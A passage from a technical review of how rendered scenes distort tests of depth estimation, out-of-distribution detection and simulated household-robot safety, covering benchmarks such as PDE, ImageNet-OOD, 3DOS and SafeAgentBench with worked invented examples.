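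### Which changes upset the models

The table gives averages over the models for 11 kinds of change. The second column is the share of the object's pixels whose depth, after fitting, is within about 2.8% of the true value (a factor of 1.25^0.125). The third column is the instability of that share. The last column is self-inconsistency measured as AbsRel, which PDE reports for five models and five kinds of change.

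| What changes | Pixels within 2.8% | Instability (percentage points) | Self-inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera rolls sideways | 75.3% | 7.2 | 2.42% |
| Thin objects block the view | 77.4% | 5.8 | Not reported |
| Camera distance and zoom | 79.0% | 7.4 | Not reported |
| Object's shape | 80.0% | 8.8 | Not reported |
| Object's material | 80.6% | 5.1 | 1.88% |
| Object's rotation | 80.9% | 5.1 | Not reported |
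| Object's position | 80.9% | 4.3 | Not reported |
| Object's size | 81.3% | 3.0 | 1.12% |
| Lighting | 81.3% | 3.0 | 1.44% |
| Camera pans or tilts | 81.4% | 5.9 | Not reported |
| Materials across the scene | 81.8% | 5.7 | 2.04% |

PDE's AbsRel tables give no unit, but percent is the only sensible reading. In the test that rolls the camera, Apple's Depth Pro has an average error of 1.70, while 81% of its pixels are within 2.8% of the true depth. An average error of 170% would be hard to reconcile with so many accurate pixels.

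Lighting had little effect, even though the rendered scenes include strong shadows. Rolling the camera reduced accuracy the most, although the rotated picture contains the same information. In the fish scene, Depth Pro's estimate for a rotated image wrongly places the middle of the fish, rather than its head, closest to the camera. In another scene, changing the focal length makes a desk appear bent in the model's depth estimate. A household robot on a flat floor rarely rolls far, but it tips when one wheel climbs the edge of a rug. SceneNet RGB-D's virtual camera never tilted sideways, so a test that uses those images cannot reveal this weakness.

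Occlusion by thin objects, such as wires or bars, also reduced accuracy. The model has to infer the shape of whatever is behind them. One version of Depth Anything V2 got a chair's shape right when there were only a few bars in front of it, but made the seat almost vertical when there were many. In a home, a chair behind a baby gate would look much the same.

Nugent and colleagues conclude that the models cannot handle new combinations of material and shape, such as a chair covered in floor tiles. The pixel scores only partly support this. Accuracy after a change of materials was about average or better, and so was stability after a change to the object's own material. But self-inconsistency was clearly higher for material changes than for lighting changes, so the estimates did change. Depth Pro's accuracy was also less stable than usual when materials changed across the whole scene.

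Changes to the object's shape produced the highest instability, but that number is harder to interpret because changing the shape, unlike changing the lighting, also changes the task. A chair with thin curved arms is harder to measure than a plain one, so some of the instability would remain even if the model were equally competent on every shape.

Depth Pro was the most accurate model, with an average error about 13% lower than that of the next best, but UniDepthV2, another large model that estimates depth in metres, was more stable. For a desk with an artificial bump on top, Depth Pro's estimate includes the bump at slightly the wrong height, while UniDepthV2's is almost flat. Ignoring unusual details may well make a model's output more stable, but it could also make the model miss a real object, such as a cup on the desk. One example cannot establish that this explains UniDepthV2's stability,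 but it does show that a tester should not choose a model by stability alone.

Part of Depth Pro's lead comes from its accuracy at the edges of objects. Many models predict a depth there that lies between the object and its background, which puts points in mid-air. PDE already ignores the outermost pixel of each object because its correct label is ambiguous. When Nugent and colleagues ignored a wider border, UniDepthV2 and a third model, MoGe, came closer to Depth Pro's accuracy. A robot usually reaches the edge of a table first, so safety tests especially need to include the border.

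### Does it help that people can see the depth?

Nugent and colleagues argue that rendered scenes suffice for this kind of test because people easily see the depth in them. The argument works well when a model fails. A person looking at the tile-covered chair can tell at once which leg is nearer, so if a model's depth estimate shows the chair as bent, the model has a real fault even though the image is rendered.

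Human judgement is less useful for interpreting a pass. People also see depth easily in grainy, blurred photographs, so they may not notice that a rendering lacks the grain, or realise that a model depends on its absence. Nor can human judgement show how often a fault will occur in real homes. A certain pattern in rendered wood might confuse the model but never occur in a photograph, in which case the model would still have a fault, but it would cause no collisions in any home. The makers of the home robot want to know how many collisions dim rooms will add, and they can't work that out from the fact that a person can see the table.

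The paper has an appendix on real-world validation, so its argument does not rest on human vision alone. Any such check of PDE applies to models that take colour images as input. It cannot validate rendered tests of a depth camera, because a colour model never receives the errors that a depth camera makes at glass and metal.

Changing one thing at a time also leaves out combinations, which the paper covers in another appendix. A robot that tips on a rug in a dim room faces two changes at once, and their effects may not simply add up. The 11 changes in the table make 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. Testing them all is feasible in a renderer but not in real living rooms.

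### When the rendering error cancels out

Testers often defend before-and-after comparisons by arguing that rendering affects both pictures equally, so if a renderer makes everything a little too easy, subtracting one error from the other removes the bias. To see when this is true, let μ be a model's error in bright rendered rooms. Using a real camera in a bright room adds *D* (the domain effect) to that error, and dimming a rendered room adds *C* (the condition effect). The interaction *I* is the extra error, beyond μ, *D* and *C*, when the room is both real and dim.

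| | Rendered | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | μ | μ + *D* |
| Dim | μ + *C* | μ + *D* + *C* + *I* |

Subtracting the bright result from the dim result gives *C* in the rendered rooms and *C* + *I* in the real ones. *D* cancels in both columns, however large it is. The rendered comparison therefore gives the correct increase only if *I* is zero.

In an invented example, a model's error is the share of images in which it misses a glass table. Dim light raises this error from 5% to 9% in rendered rooms, and from 8% to 20% on a real camera, whose image noise the renderer does not model. The baseline error μ is therefore 5%, the camera effect *D* is 3 percentage points, the dim-light effect *C* is 4 and their interaction *I* is 8. An engineer who relied on the renderings would expect dim light to add 4 points, but on the camera it adds 12. The relative increase is also smaller in the renderings,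 at a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.5 on the camera.

In the earlier notation, where *b* is the rendered failure rate minus the real one, *b* is −3 in the bright room and −11 in the dim room. The interaction is the difference between these two values.

Camera noise is a likely source of such an interaction because its importance depends on the light. If a pixel collects *N* photons' worth of signal and the electronics add noise of size *r*, the signal-to-noise ratio is

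*N* / √(*N* + *r*²).

With *r* = 5, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, and the grain is practically invisible. With 100 photons, the ratio falls to about 9. If a renderer only dims the lamps, the picture gets darker without this grain, and brightening it recovers nearly everything. A real camera can collect more light with a longer exposure, but on a moving robot this blurs the image, and the renderer has to reproduce that blur too.

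PDE's lighting result is good evidence that moving lamps and adding shadows have little effect on the estimated shape of an object. But how a model copes with a dim living room also depends on the camera.

For systems that take depth as input, the interaction *I* can be the entire effect. Replacing a wooden tabletop with glass leaves exact rendered depth unchanged, so for a robot that uses depth to decide when to stop, the rendered effect *C* is zero and every additional collision with a real camera is part of *I*. Rendered tests can measure some of that effect if they simulate the sensor and reproduce the right errors for the material.

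Interactions can also be negative. Closing the curtains blocks the infrared sunlight that hides a depth camera's projected dots, so the real camera may work better in the darker room. A rendered test with exact depth would not show this improvement.

### Simulated weather and real weather

Estimating an interaction requires making the same change in synthetic and real scenes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, though with road scenes rather than rooms. They took models trained to label every pixel of street photographs and tested them on two kinds of altered images. The synthetic images were ordinary street photographs with one of 15 filters, such as noise, blur, fog or snow, applied at medium strength. The real images came from ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken at night and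 in fog, rain and snow.

For each pair of conditions, they calculated the correlation across models between the two mean IoU scores.

| Filter | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that filters can reliably stand in for real conditions, so researchers need not photograph the real ones. Their individual results are much less encouraging. Scores on images with artificial fog are a poor predictor of scores in real fog, and a filter that overlays a picture of frost on the street is a better one. The snow filter has the highest correlation, although its images look different from real snow to a person. How realistic a filter looks is evidently separate from how well it predicts a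 model's behaviour, which is a further problem for the argument from human vision.

The standard brightness filter did poorly at imitating night because it makes a picture lighter. A filter that darkened the picture and added sensor noise might have done better, so this result does not show that simulation in general fails at night.

Even the correlation of 0.76 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares scores and not losses. A good model tends to score well in any weather. Suppose the models' scores in clear weather have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their losses under the filter and in real weather each have a standard deviation of 5. If the two losses are unrelated to each other and to the clear-weather scores, the correlation between the final scores is still

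10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

So a correlation of this size could arise even if the filters were useless for predicting which models lose the most performance in real weather. For the home robot, the relevant comparison is between the performance lost to dimming in rendered rooms and in real ones.

The real photographs in the comparison also differ in more than weather, because ACDC's show different moments and streets from the filtered ones. The filters are applied to real photographs, which already contain a real camera's noise and real materials. A fully rendered room has to simulate both, so it can be wrong in more ways. The study is still a useful warning that a good average can hide a failed night test when the snow test works.

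### Rendered scenes that are harder than photographs

The danger so far has mostly been that renderings are too easy, but *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Its benchmark, Common-O, shows a model two pictures of household objects and asks which objects appear in both. The model must name every shared object and no others. About 45% of the roughly 10,500 examples use photographs that four of the researchers took with their phones. The other 55% use Unreal Engine 5 renderings, which, like the photographs, show three to seven objects per scene.

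The best two models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, got 35% of the examples right. Both are now old, so that figure doesn't show how well current systems would do. Most of the stronger models did worse on the renderings than on the photographs. The difference was smaller for weak models, whose accuracy was already low. Ross and colleagues plot how much the photographs and the renderings each contribute to a model's total accuracy. Photographs make up 45% of the examples, so if they supply more than half of a 35% total, accuracy must be at least 39% on photographs and at most 32% on renderings.

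Rendering may not be the cause. The researchers used phones to photograph objects at their natural sizes on simple backgrounds. The program placed objects on surfaces such as green marble and aluminium and rescaled them to prevent overlap, which could make a rubber duck as large as a remote control. Ross and colleagues mention these choices as possible reasons, along with a domain shift from the models' training data. The photographs and renderings do not show matching scenes, so the results cannot separate these explanations. A matched test would render the same arrangements as the phone photographs, with every object at its natural size.

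Either way, an absolute failure rate from such renderings would be too pessimistic for photographs. A safety team might accept that as a margin of caution, but engineers may waste months fixing failures caused by giant ducks. Tests of an OOD detector can also be misleading if the rendering itself is out of distribution.

Common-O also has a harder, entirely synthetic set with 8 to 16 objects per scene, on which no model scored above about 1%. The drop from 35% could be partly due to the lack of photographs, but it is so large that the additional objects must account for most of it.

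*SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) also uses Unreal Engine 5, to test whether vision models represent where objects are in relation to each other. Its five environments, which include a forest and a city, are all outdoors, so the results are not for indoor scenes. The vision model, which stays fixed, receives a picture with two objects. A small additional network, called a probe, then uses the model's internal representation to decide whether one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other. One version of the task defines these directions from the camera's viewpoint, and the other from the viewpoint of a person standing in the scene, as when somebody asks a robot to put a cup down on her left.

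VGGT, a network that had already learned to estimate depth and camera positions, did best. Averaged over the five environments, its accuracy was 96% from the camera's viewpoint and 77% from the person's, where guessing would give 25%. This is another before-and-after comparison, in which the viewpoint changes. The drop of about 19 points would hold for photographs only if rendering affected the difficulty of both versions equally. If the rendered person's face and posture were slightly unclear, only the version from the person's viewpoint would be affected, because the model has to work out which way the person is looking.

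The choice of probe made an even larger difference. With a simple probe that averages over the whole image, VGGT scored 56% from the camera's viewpoint instead of 96%. Averaging lost the information, which was mostly in the representations of small image patches. A low score on a spatial test can therefore be caused by the probe.

The test also has easy geometry. To avoid ambiguous labels, Kargin and colleagues discard every scene in which the second object lies within 15 degrees of a diagonal between two directions. This removes a third of the circle, including ordinary obstacles such as a laundry basket ahead of the robot and to the left. Each probe is also trained and tested in the same environment with the same kinds of object, so a high score does not mean that the skill will carry over to a new place.

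Kargin and colleagues describe their images as close to photorealistic and similar to the models' training data. Common-O's renderings came from the same engine but still proved harder than photographs. The choice of objects, sizes and backgrounds can make a scene unfamiliar even when the rendering is good.

### Making the same change in a real room

The home robot's makers can estimate the interaction for lighting. They put the robot's camera on a tripod in front of a glass table, measure the table's position with a tape measure, and take pictures with the lamp at full power and then turned down. Nothing moves, so one tape measurement works for both lamp settings. To estimate *I*, they subtract the increase in error in their rendered rooms from the increase in the real ones.

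Changing only the material is a little harder, because replacing a wooden table with a glass one also changes its shape. Covering the glass with opaque matte film changes the surface but barely changes the table's dimensions. A wedge under one wheel rolls the camera by a known angle, and a real baby gate provides the bars.

In the invented case, where the real error rose from 8% to 20%, 150 independent images in each light would give a 95% margin of error of about 8 points on the 12-point rise. That is just small enough to rule out the 4-point rise predicted from the renderings. Using the same camera positions in both lights should narrow the margin. The images would not be independent if they all showed a single table, because a model that misses the table from one position will probably miss it from the next. A few pictures in each of many living rooms would be more informative.

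## How rendering distorts tests of out-of-distribution detection

No matter how many living rooms the robot's makers photograph, some customer will own an object that was in none of them. An OOD detector should flag such objects as unfamiliar. Testing the detector requires images of unfamiliar objects, and rendering can produce them quickly. A program can put a baby gate into a thousand rooms overnight. But if the familiar test images are photographs and the unfamiliar ones are renders, a detector can do well by telling renders from photographs, even if it doesn't respond to the gate at all.

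### Turning a network's output into a score

Many detectors add a calculation to a finished image classifier without changing the classifier itself. For each known class *k*, the classifier outputs a number *z*ₖ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The simplest standard detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), treats an image as unfamiliar when even the most likely class has a low probability:

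*u* = 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ.

If the logits for table, chair and sofa are 4, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 0.94 and *u* is 0.06. Logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give a *u* of 0.49.

The other standard method uses the features, which are the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. From the training images, it calculates the average features *μ*_c of each class and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how much the features normally vary, alone and together. For an image with features *h*, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

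*u* = min_c (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c).

If the features are uncorrelated, each one adds to the score the square of its distance from the class average, measured in standard deviations. A feature three standard deviations from the average adds 9, even if it barely changed in absolute terms.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither MSP nor the Mahalanobis score measures whether an image comes from a new distribution. MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures whether the features are unusual. They trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, because nothing in training had taught the network to tell dogs from cats. MSP can also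 raise false alarms, for instance when a photograph contains two known objects and the classifier splits the probability between them.

Nothing in either formula separates a new object from a new kind of picture.

### An invented detector that notices rendering

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of living rooms. Its unfamiliarity scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and photographs of known objects average 0. An unknown object raises the average by 0.5, and rendering raises it by 1.5. If the two effects add, renders of unknown objects average 2.

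The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of √2. If the averages of the unfamiliar and familiar sets differ by *δ*,

AUROC = Φ(*δ* / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability.

When both sets are photographs, *δ* is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.64, which is poor. When only the unknown objects are rendered, *δ* is 2 and the AUROC rises to 0.92. Comparing renders of familiar tables and sofas with photographs of the same things gives an AUROC of 0.86, even though the test contains no unknown objects.

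The difference is even larger once the detector's makers choose a threshold. If they set it so that 5% of photographs of familiar objects cause a false alarm, the detector flags 64% of the rendered unknown objects but only 13% of the real ones.

If the makers had trained the classifier on rendered rooms instead, photographs would be unfamiliar to it. With the same numbers and a threshold set on renders, the robot would raise a false alarm in 44% of its images of ordinary furniture in real homes. Resetting the threshold on real photographs would bring false alarms back to 5%, but the detector would flag only 13% of real unknown objects.

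All of this assumes that the effects of rendering and novelty are additive, but they may not be. For example, the MSP score cannot exceed 1, so if rendering alone pushes it close to its maximum, an unknown object can raise it only slightly. The same kind of interaction can spoil a before-and-after comparison of lighting.

### ImageNet-OOD and what came after

Tests made entirely of photographs have a milder version of this problem. Researchers often take the familiar images from one collection and the unfamiliar ones from another, and the collections differ in more than their objects. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector, notes that the commonly used "far-OOD" sets also differ in appearance from the familiar images, which makes them easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

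In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a test set to remove most of that difference. They took the unknown objects from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes the 1,000 familiar classes, so both sets of images were collected the same way. They spent 26 hours checking by hand for ambiguous classes and wrong labels, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. They ran nine detectors on 13 networks and compared these new objects with familiar objects in ordinary photographs, other artistic styles and sketches.

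| Detector | AUROC, familiar objects in ordinary photographs | In other styles | In sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Distance to similar training images | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

A value below 0.5 means the detector usually scored familiar objects in an unusual style as less familiar than new objects in ordinary photographs. In the invented example, comparing renders of known objects with photographs of unknown ones would similarly give 0.24.

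A sketch may be a bigger change than a new object, so Yang and colleagues also compared images that a separate network measured as equally distant from the familiar photographs. Three recent detectors still responded more to style than to new objects. This comparison depends on the separate network's measure of distance, which may underrate style. In a simpler demonstration with one photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still identified the bird with 98% confidence after a zoom, but ViM ranked the picture as more familiar than only 62% of the new-object images, down from 99%.

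Even on networks with random weights, which had not learned from any images, the detectors tended to score blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Their results on images of new objects were near chance. Some of the detectors' response to image appearance was therefore present before any training.

Yang and colleagues concluded that modern detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, but later work casts doubt on this as a general rule. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided photographs into eight levels of difference in content and eight in style. With MSP, the AUROC rose by about 0.056 for each level of content and fell by about 0.02 for each level of style, so content mattered more. One likely reason the results differ is that these photographs varied much less in style than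 the sketches did.

Long and colleagues then used an image generator to produce pictures in 51 styles, including paper cut-outs and pixel art. They compared two standard detectors and found that the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by 0.029 per level of style, while MSP's rose by only 0.002. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC also rose by 0.027 per level of content, though levels of style and content aren't equivalent units. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) found a similar split in medical and industrial images, where changing the colour of an artefact hurt feature-based detectors more than confidence-based ones. The home robot's makers therefore shouldn't assume that the detector that performs best on renders will also perform best on photographs.

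Newer methods have not settled the matter. Li and colleagues estimated that even with the features of a very large network trained on images from across the internet, more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD is unavoidable. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best choice among detectors built on models that link images and text depends on the set of familiar images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test that mixes altered images of known objects into the familiar set, and an older method, ASH, beat the paper's new method on that test.

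*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports strong results on the hardest pairing, which requires telling altered images of known objects from ordinary images of new ones. Its detector checks whether the parts of an object fit together, which depends less on appearance. But the full version processes only about one image a second, so a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel half a metre between checks. A faster variant processes 85 images a second with somewhat lower accuracy.

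### What gives a synthetic image away

Very few studies apply directly to home robots, and no published study appears to test OOD detectors on matching rendered and real indoor RGB-D images. Even for ordinary photographs, most detectors are designed for classifiers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft landing, finds very few for systems that also have to locate objects.

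The closest measurements for colour images use AI-generated pictures, which can show different signs of being synthetic than renders do. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) used two image generators, made 25 pictures of each familiar ImageNet class with each one, and compared them with photographs. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, MSP separated the generated pictures from the photographs with an AUROC of 0.65, and a Mahalanobis score averaged over all layers reached 0.72. On an older network, the figures were 0.56 and 0.61.

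An AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a *δ* of about 0.5, a third of the rendering effect in the invented example. MSP reached an AUROC of 0.91 on new classes with the same transformer, so new classes had a much larger effect than image generation did. However, some of the new-class images came from other photograph collections, so they may also have differed in appearance. It is unknown whether a rendered living room is a stronger or weaker cue than these generated pictures.

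Long and colleagues found that most detectors did better on generated images than on photographs when the content was close to the familiar classes. They suggest that networks can pick up patterns specific to generated images even when content and style match. One detector, GradNorm, did much worse, probably because of the number of objects shown rather than image quality. Generated images tended to show one object, while many photographs showed several. Tidy rendered rooms could distort a detector's score in the same way.

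Some differences between real and synthetic images are invisible to people. According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), common datasets for training AI-image detectors store real pictures as JPEG files and generated ones as PNG, so the detector partly learns to "guess the format". JPEG compression leaves faint traces that a network can learn. A robot's makers could easily make the same mistake by saving camera images in one format and renders in the other.

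Camera noise is another possible cue. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that splits an image into a smooth part and fine detail, and learns what detail normally accompanies the smooth part. The researchers tested it on artificially degraded photographs, but a render without camera grain would probably also stand out. They warn that resizing changes fine detail, so a test that shrinks only the renders adds another cue.

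Rendering can also lower the unfamiliarity score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) gives a depth network a second output that redraws the input picture, and flags the picture when the average error in the redrawing is too large. A smooth rendered wall may be easier to redraw than a grainy photograph of one. If rendering lowered the score by 0.5 in the invented example, it would cancel the effect of an unknown object. The AUROC for photographs of known objects against renders of unknown ones would be 0.5, and the makers would reject a detector that works, though poorly, on real images.

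These cues may also be specific to the software that made the pictures. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers separated small photographs from generated pictures almost perfectly when the generators had been used in training, but several often labeled pictures from a held-out generator as real. A detector's results on one renderer's images may therefore be a poor guide to its results on another's.

### Training a detector on rendered unknowns

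The makers might also use rendered baby gates to train the detector. One method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a set of unfamiliar images. If all of those images are renders and all the familiar ones are photographs, the classifier can learn to lower its confidence on renders instead of on unfamiliar objects.

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, tested on photographs, improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. They also added an "unseen" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unseen but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Training on rendered baby gates might therefore help a detector flag other barriers in a real home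 but not help it flag a sleeping cat.

### Household objects as point clouds

The closest study to indoor RGB-D testing is *3DOS* (Alliegro, Cappio Borlino and Tommasi, 2022). It uses colourless point clouds of single objects, mostly household ones. The synthetic clouds are sampled from clean digital models, while the real ones are scans with noise, missing parts and pieces of the background. In one track, networks learn from synthetic clouds of five classes, such as chairs, sofas and shelves. The detector must then separate real scans of those classes from real scans of ten others, including beds, bags and pillows.

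Both test sets in this track are real scans, so the detector can't raise its score by telling synthetic objects from scans. Any loss comes from applying a synthetically trained network to scans. The table gives the average AUROC for two detectors on two types of network. The prototype detector learns a typical set of features for each class and measures how closely a new object's features match those of the closest class.

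| Detector and network | Synthetic training and test | Synthetic training, real test | Real training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, DGCNN | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Prototype, DGCNN | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| MSP, PointNet++ | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Prototype, PointNet++ | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

With DGCNN trained on synthetic data, the prototype detector is slightly better than MSP on synthetic test objects but clearly worse on real scans. Anyone who chose between them using synthetic objects would have picked the wrong one for real scans, although the same choice would have been right with PointNet++.

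The columns don't isolate the domain gap, because each track uses different known and unknown classes. The synthetic track includes aeroplanes and guitars, which are easy to tell from furniture. But the results on real scans are too poor for a safety system. After synthetic training, an MSP threshold on DGCNN that accepted 95% of known objects also accepted 91% of unknown ones. All the point clouds are scaled to a standard size, which makes a microwave hard to tell from a dishwasher, whereas a robot's depth camera would supply the true size.

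### Missing depth as a cue

The depth channel of an RGB-D image can also reveal that the image was rendered. Exact rendered depth has a value at every pixel, while depth from a real camera has missing values at glass, metal and object edges. If every real image has some missing depth values, counting them is enough to separate real from rendered images with an AUROC of 1.

The share of missing depth pixels can easily dominate a Mahalanobis score. Suppose one feature tracks this share and does not correlate with the others, and that the share averages 8% in the real training images, with a standard deviation of 2%. A render with complete depth is four standard deviations from the mean, which adds 4² = 16 to the score, while a baby gate that moves another feature by one standard deviation adds 1.

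The problem is worse for a network trained on exact depth, because the share of missing pixels hardly varied in training. If that share had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, an ordinary real image with 8% of its depth missing would be 80 standard deviations away and would add 6,400 to the squared distance. The detector would therefore flag every real room as out-of-distribution.

Holes in a depth image are also real evidence about an object's surface. If the unknown test objects are glass vases photographed with a real depth camera, a detector that counts holes will correctly flag many of them as unknown. In a home, the same detector would overlook an unfamiliar gate made of painted wood and flag a familiar metal lamp. The known and unknown sets therefore both need some matte and some shiny objects.

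Sensor simulation weakens the cue but may leave a different one, for example if simulated depth has more holes than the real camera's. Developers can check for this by running the detector on colour alone, on depth alone and on a black-and-white map of the holes. If the map alone separates real from rendered images, a high AUROC from a test that mixes them is little evidence that the detector can recognise out-of-distribution scenes. *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World* (2024) describes a door-detection system for robots that uses only colour because of such gaps and noise in the depth data. Using only colour removes the depth cue, but a robot still needs distances to avoid the door.

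### Which inputs should trigger an alarm

So far, an OOD alarm for a rendered sofa has counted as a mistake if sofas are a known class, because OOD detection has meant detecting new classes. *COOkeD* takes this view on the grounds that a classifier should be able to recognize a known object whatever its style or lighting.

Others want the detector to flag any image the model is likely to get wrong, whether or not the object is new. *OODBench* (2026) describes research as moving from detecting new classes towards this aim, called failure detection. Failure detection suits a robot because hitting a familiar table in poor light does as much damage as hitting an unfamiliar one.

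Some researchers take the broader view that a detector should flag every kind of shift. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that giving a warning can be easier than giving a correct answer, and that some systems need to recognise that an image is synthetic whether or not they can classify it. Viviers and colleagues want to detect sensor faults. They also object to defining an unfamiliar image by one model's errors, because each model would then have its own definition.

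The views disagree about which alarms count as correct:

| Input | New-class detection | Failure detection | Detection of any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render of a known table, named correctly | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Render of a known table, named wrongly | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Ordinary photograph of a known table, named wrongly | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Photograph of an unknown object | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

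The definition of out-of-distribution can change which detector performs better. On ImageNet-OOD and ordinary photographs, a largest-logit detector was better than MSP at finding new classes, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80. MSP was better at detecting failures, with 0.87 against 0.84. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to familiar photographs that the classifier had misclassified, and found that the largest logit made these photographs look more familiar.

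Li and colleagues object to flagging changes in appearance because good networks are designed to ignore many of them. A classifier that recognises a sofa equally well in lamplight and daylight gives the detector little to react to, and making it unsure in lamplight would make it a worse classifier. They want developers to decide first whether the system should cope with a given change or report it. Failure detection seems to suit the home robot best, but "failure" should mean a collision, because an alarm is no use when the robot mistakes a baby gate for a chair and still stops in time.

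Rendering can also distort tests of failure detection. Suppose a classifier gets 5 of 100 photographs wrong and 30 of 100 renders. A detector that flags every render and no photograph catches 30 of the 35 errors, with 70 false alarms among the 165 correct answers. Its AUROC is 0.72, although it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones within either set. *I-FailSense*, a 2025 paper on robot failure detection, offers some evidence that simulated failures can also impair training. Its best results on real recordings came from training the final detection layers only on real failures, though earlier training on simulated ones still helped the rest of the network.

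### A four-cell test

Test makers need four sets of images to separate the effect of rendering from the effect of an unknown object. These are photographs of known objects, renderings of known objects, photographs of unknown objects, and renderings of unknown objects. The table shows what each pair of sets measures for a classifier trained on photographs, and gives the AUROC from the invented example.

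| Treated as familiar | Treated as unfamiliar | What the comparison measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, known | Photographs, unknown | Detection of unknown objects by the real camera | 0.64 |
| Renders, known | Renders, unknown | Detection of unknown objects within the renderer | 0.64 |
| Photographs, known | Renders, known | Reaction to rendering alone | 0.86 |
| Photographs, unknown | Renders, unknown | Reaction to rendering when the object is unknown | 0.86 |
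| Photographs, known | Renders, unknown | Both effects together | 0.92 |
| Renders, known | Photographs, unknown | Whether an unknown object outweighs rendering | 0.24 |

The average scores also show whether the effects add. The interaction is

*I* = (rendered unknown − rendered known) − (real unknown − real known).

In the example, *I* = (2 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 0) = 0, so a test made entirely of renders gives the right AUROC. If renders of unknown objects averaged 1.6 instead of 2, *I* would be −0.4 and the AUROC on renders would fall to 0.53, while the AUROC on real images would stay at 0.64.

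*Face4FairShifts* (2025) already implements parts of this design for face images. It reports separate results for new classes within one visual style, new classes across styles, and changes of style alone. Its classes are age groups, so the scores don't apply to furniture, but the same separation would work for rooms.

The home robot's makers could photograph baby gates in real living rooms and render the same gates at the same size, with the same amount of clutter around them. Both sets should be resized in the same way and saved in the same file format. With 100 independent photographs of known objects and 100 of unknown ones, an AUROC of 0.64 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. As with the glass table, a few pictures from each of many homes are more useful than many pictures of one gate.

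## Safety tests of household robots and agents in simulated rooms

A robot can recognise every object in a kitchen and still push a fork into a switched-on toaster. Testing for such mistakes in a real kitchen would be dangerous, so researchers use simulated ones. In most of these tests, a language model plans for the robot by taking an instruction and a description of the room and choosing actions such as "open fridge" from a fixed list. The simulator then carries them out.

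The description given to the planner may be a rendered picture, but often it is a list of object names taken directly from the simulator. A planner that receives such a list doesn't have to recognize objects in images, so its score is weak evidence of whether it would detect a real hazard through a camera.

### Dangerous instructions: SafeAgentBench

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests planners on 750 tasks in AI2-THOR, the simulator that also runs ProcTHOR's houses. The 450 hazardous tasks cover five kinds of harm to people (fire, electric shock, explosion, poisoning and slipping) and five kinds of damage to property. In 300 of these, the instruction spells out the dangerous steps, such as putting an egg in the microwave and starting it. Each of the 300 has a harmless counterpart, such as microwaving a potato instead of an egg. Another 100 hazardous tasks describe a harm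 at four levels of abstraction, and the last 50 are longer jobs with a safety requirement, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on.

The team compared nine planner designs, all using GPT-4, and largely kept each design's own way of observing the room. Six process no images. Five of those get the simulator's list of objects in view, and the sixth gets only a list of possible actions. Of the other three, one runs an object detector on the rendered colour image and two pass the image to a model that accepts images. The test environment does not supply depth data.

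Yin and colleagues scored the plans in two ways. The first checks the simulator's state after the plan has run, for example whether a vase is broken. But AI2-THOR has no "wet" state, so this method cannot confirm that the robot poured water over something. The second asks GPT-4 whether the plan would work, and its judgments matched people's about 91% of the time.

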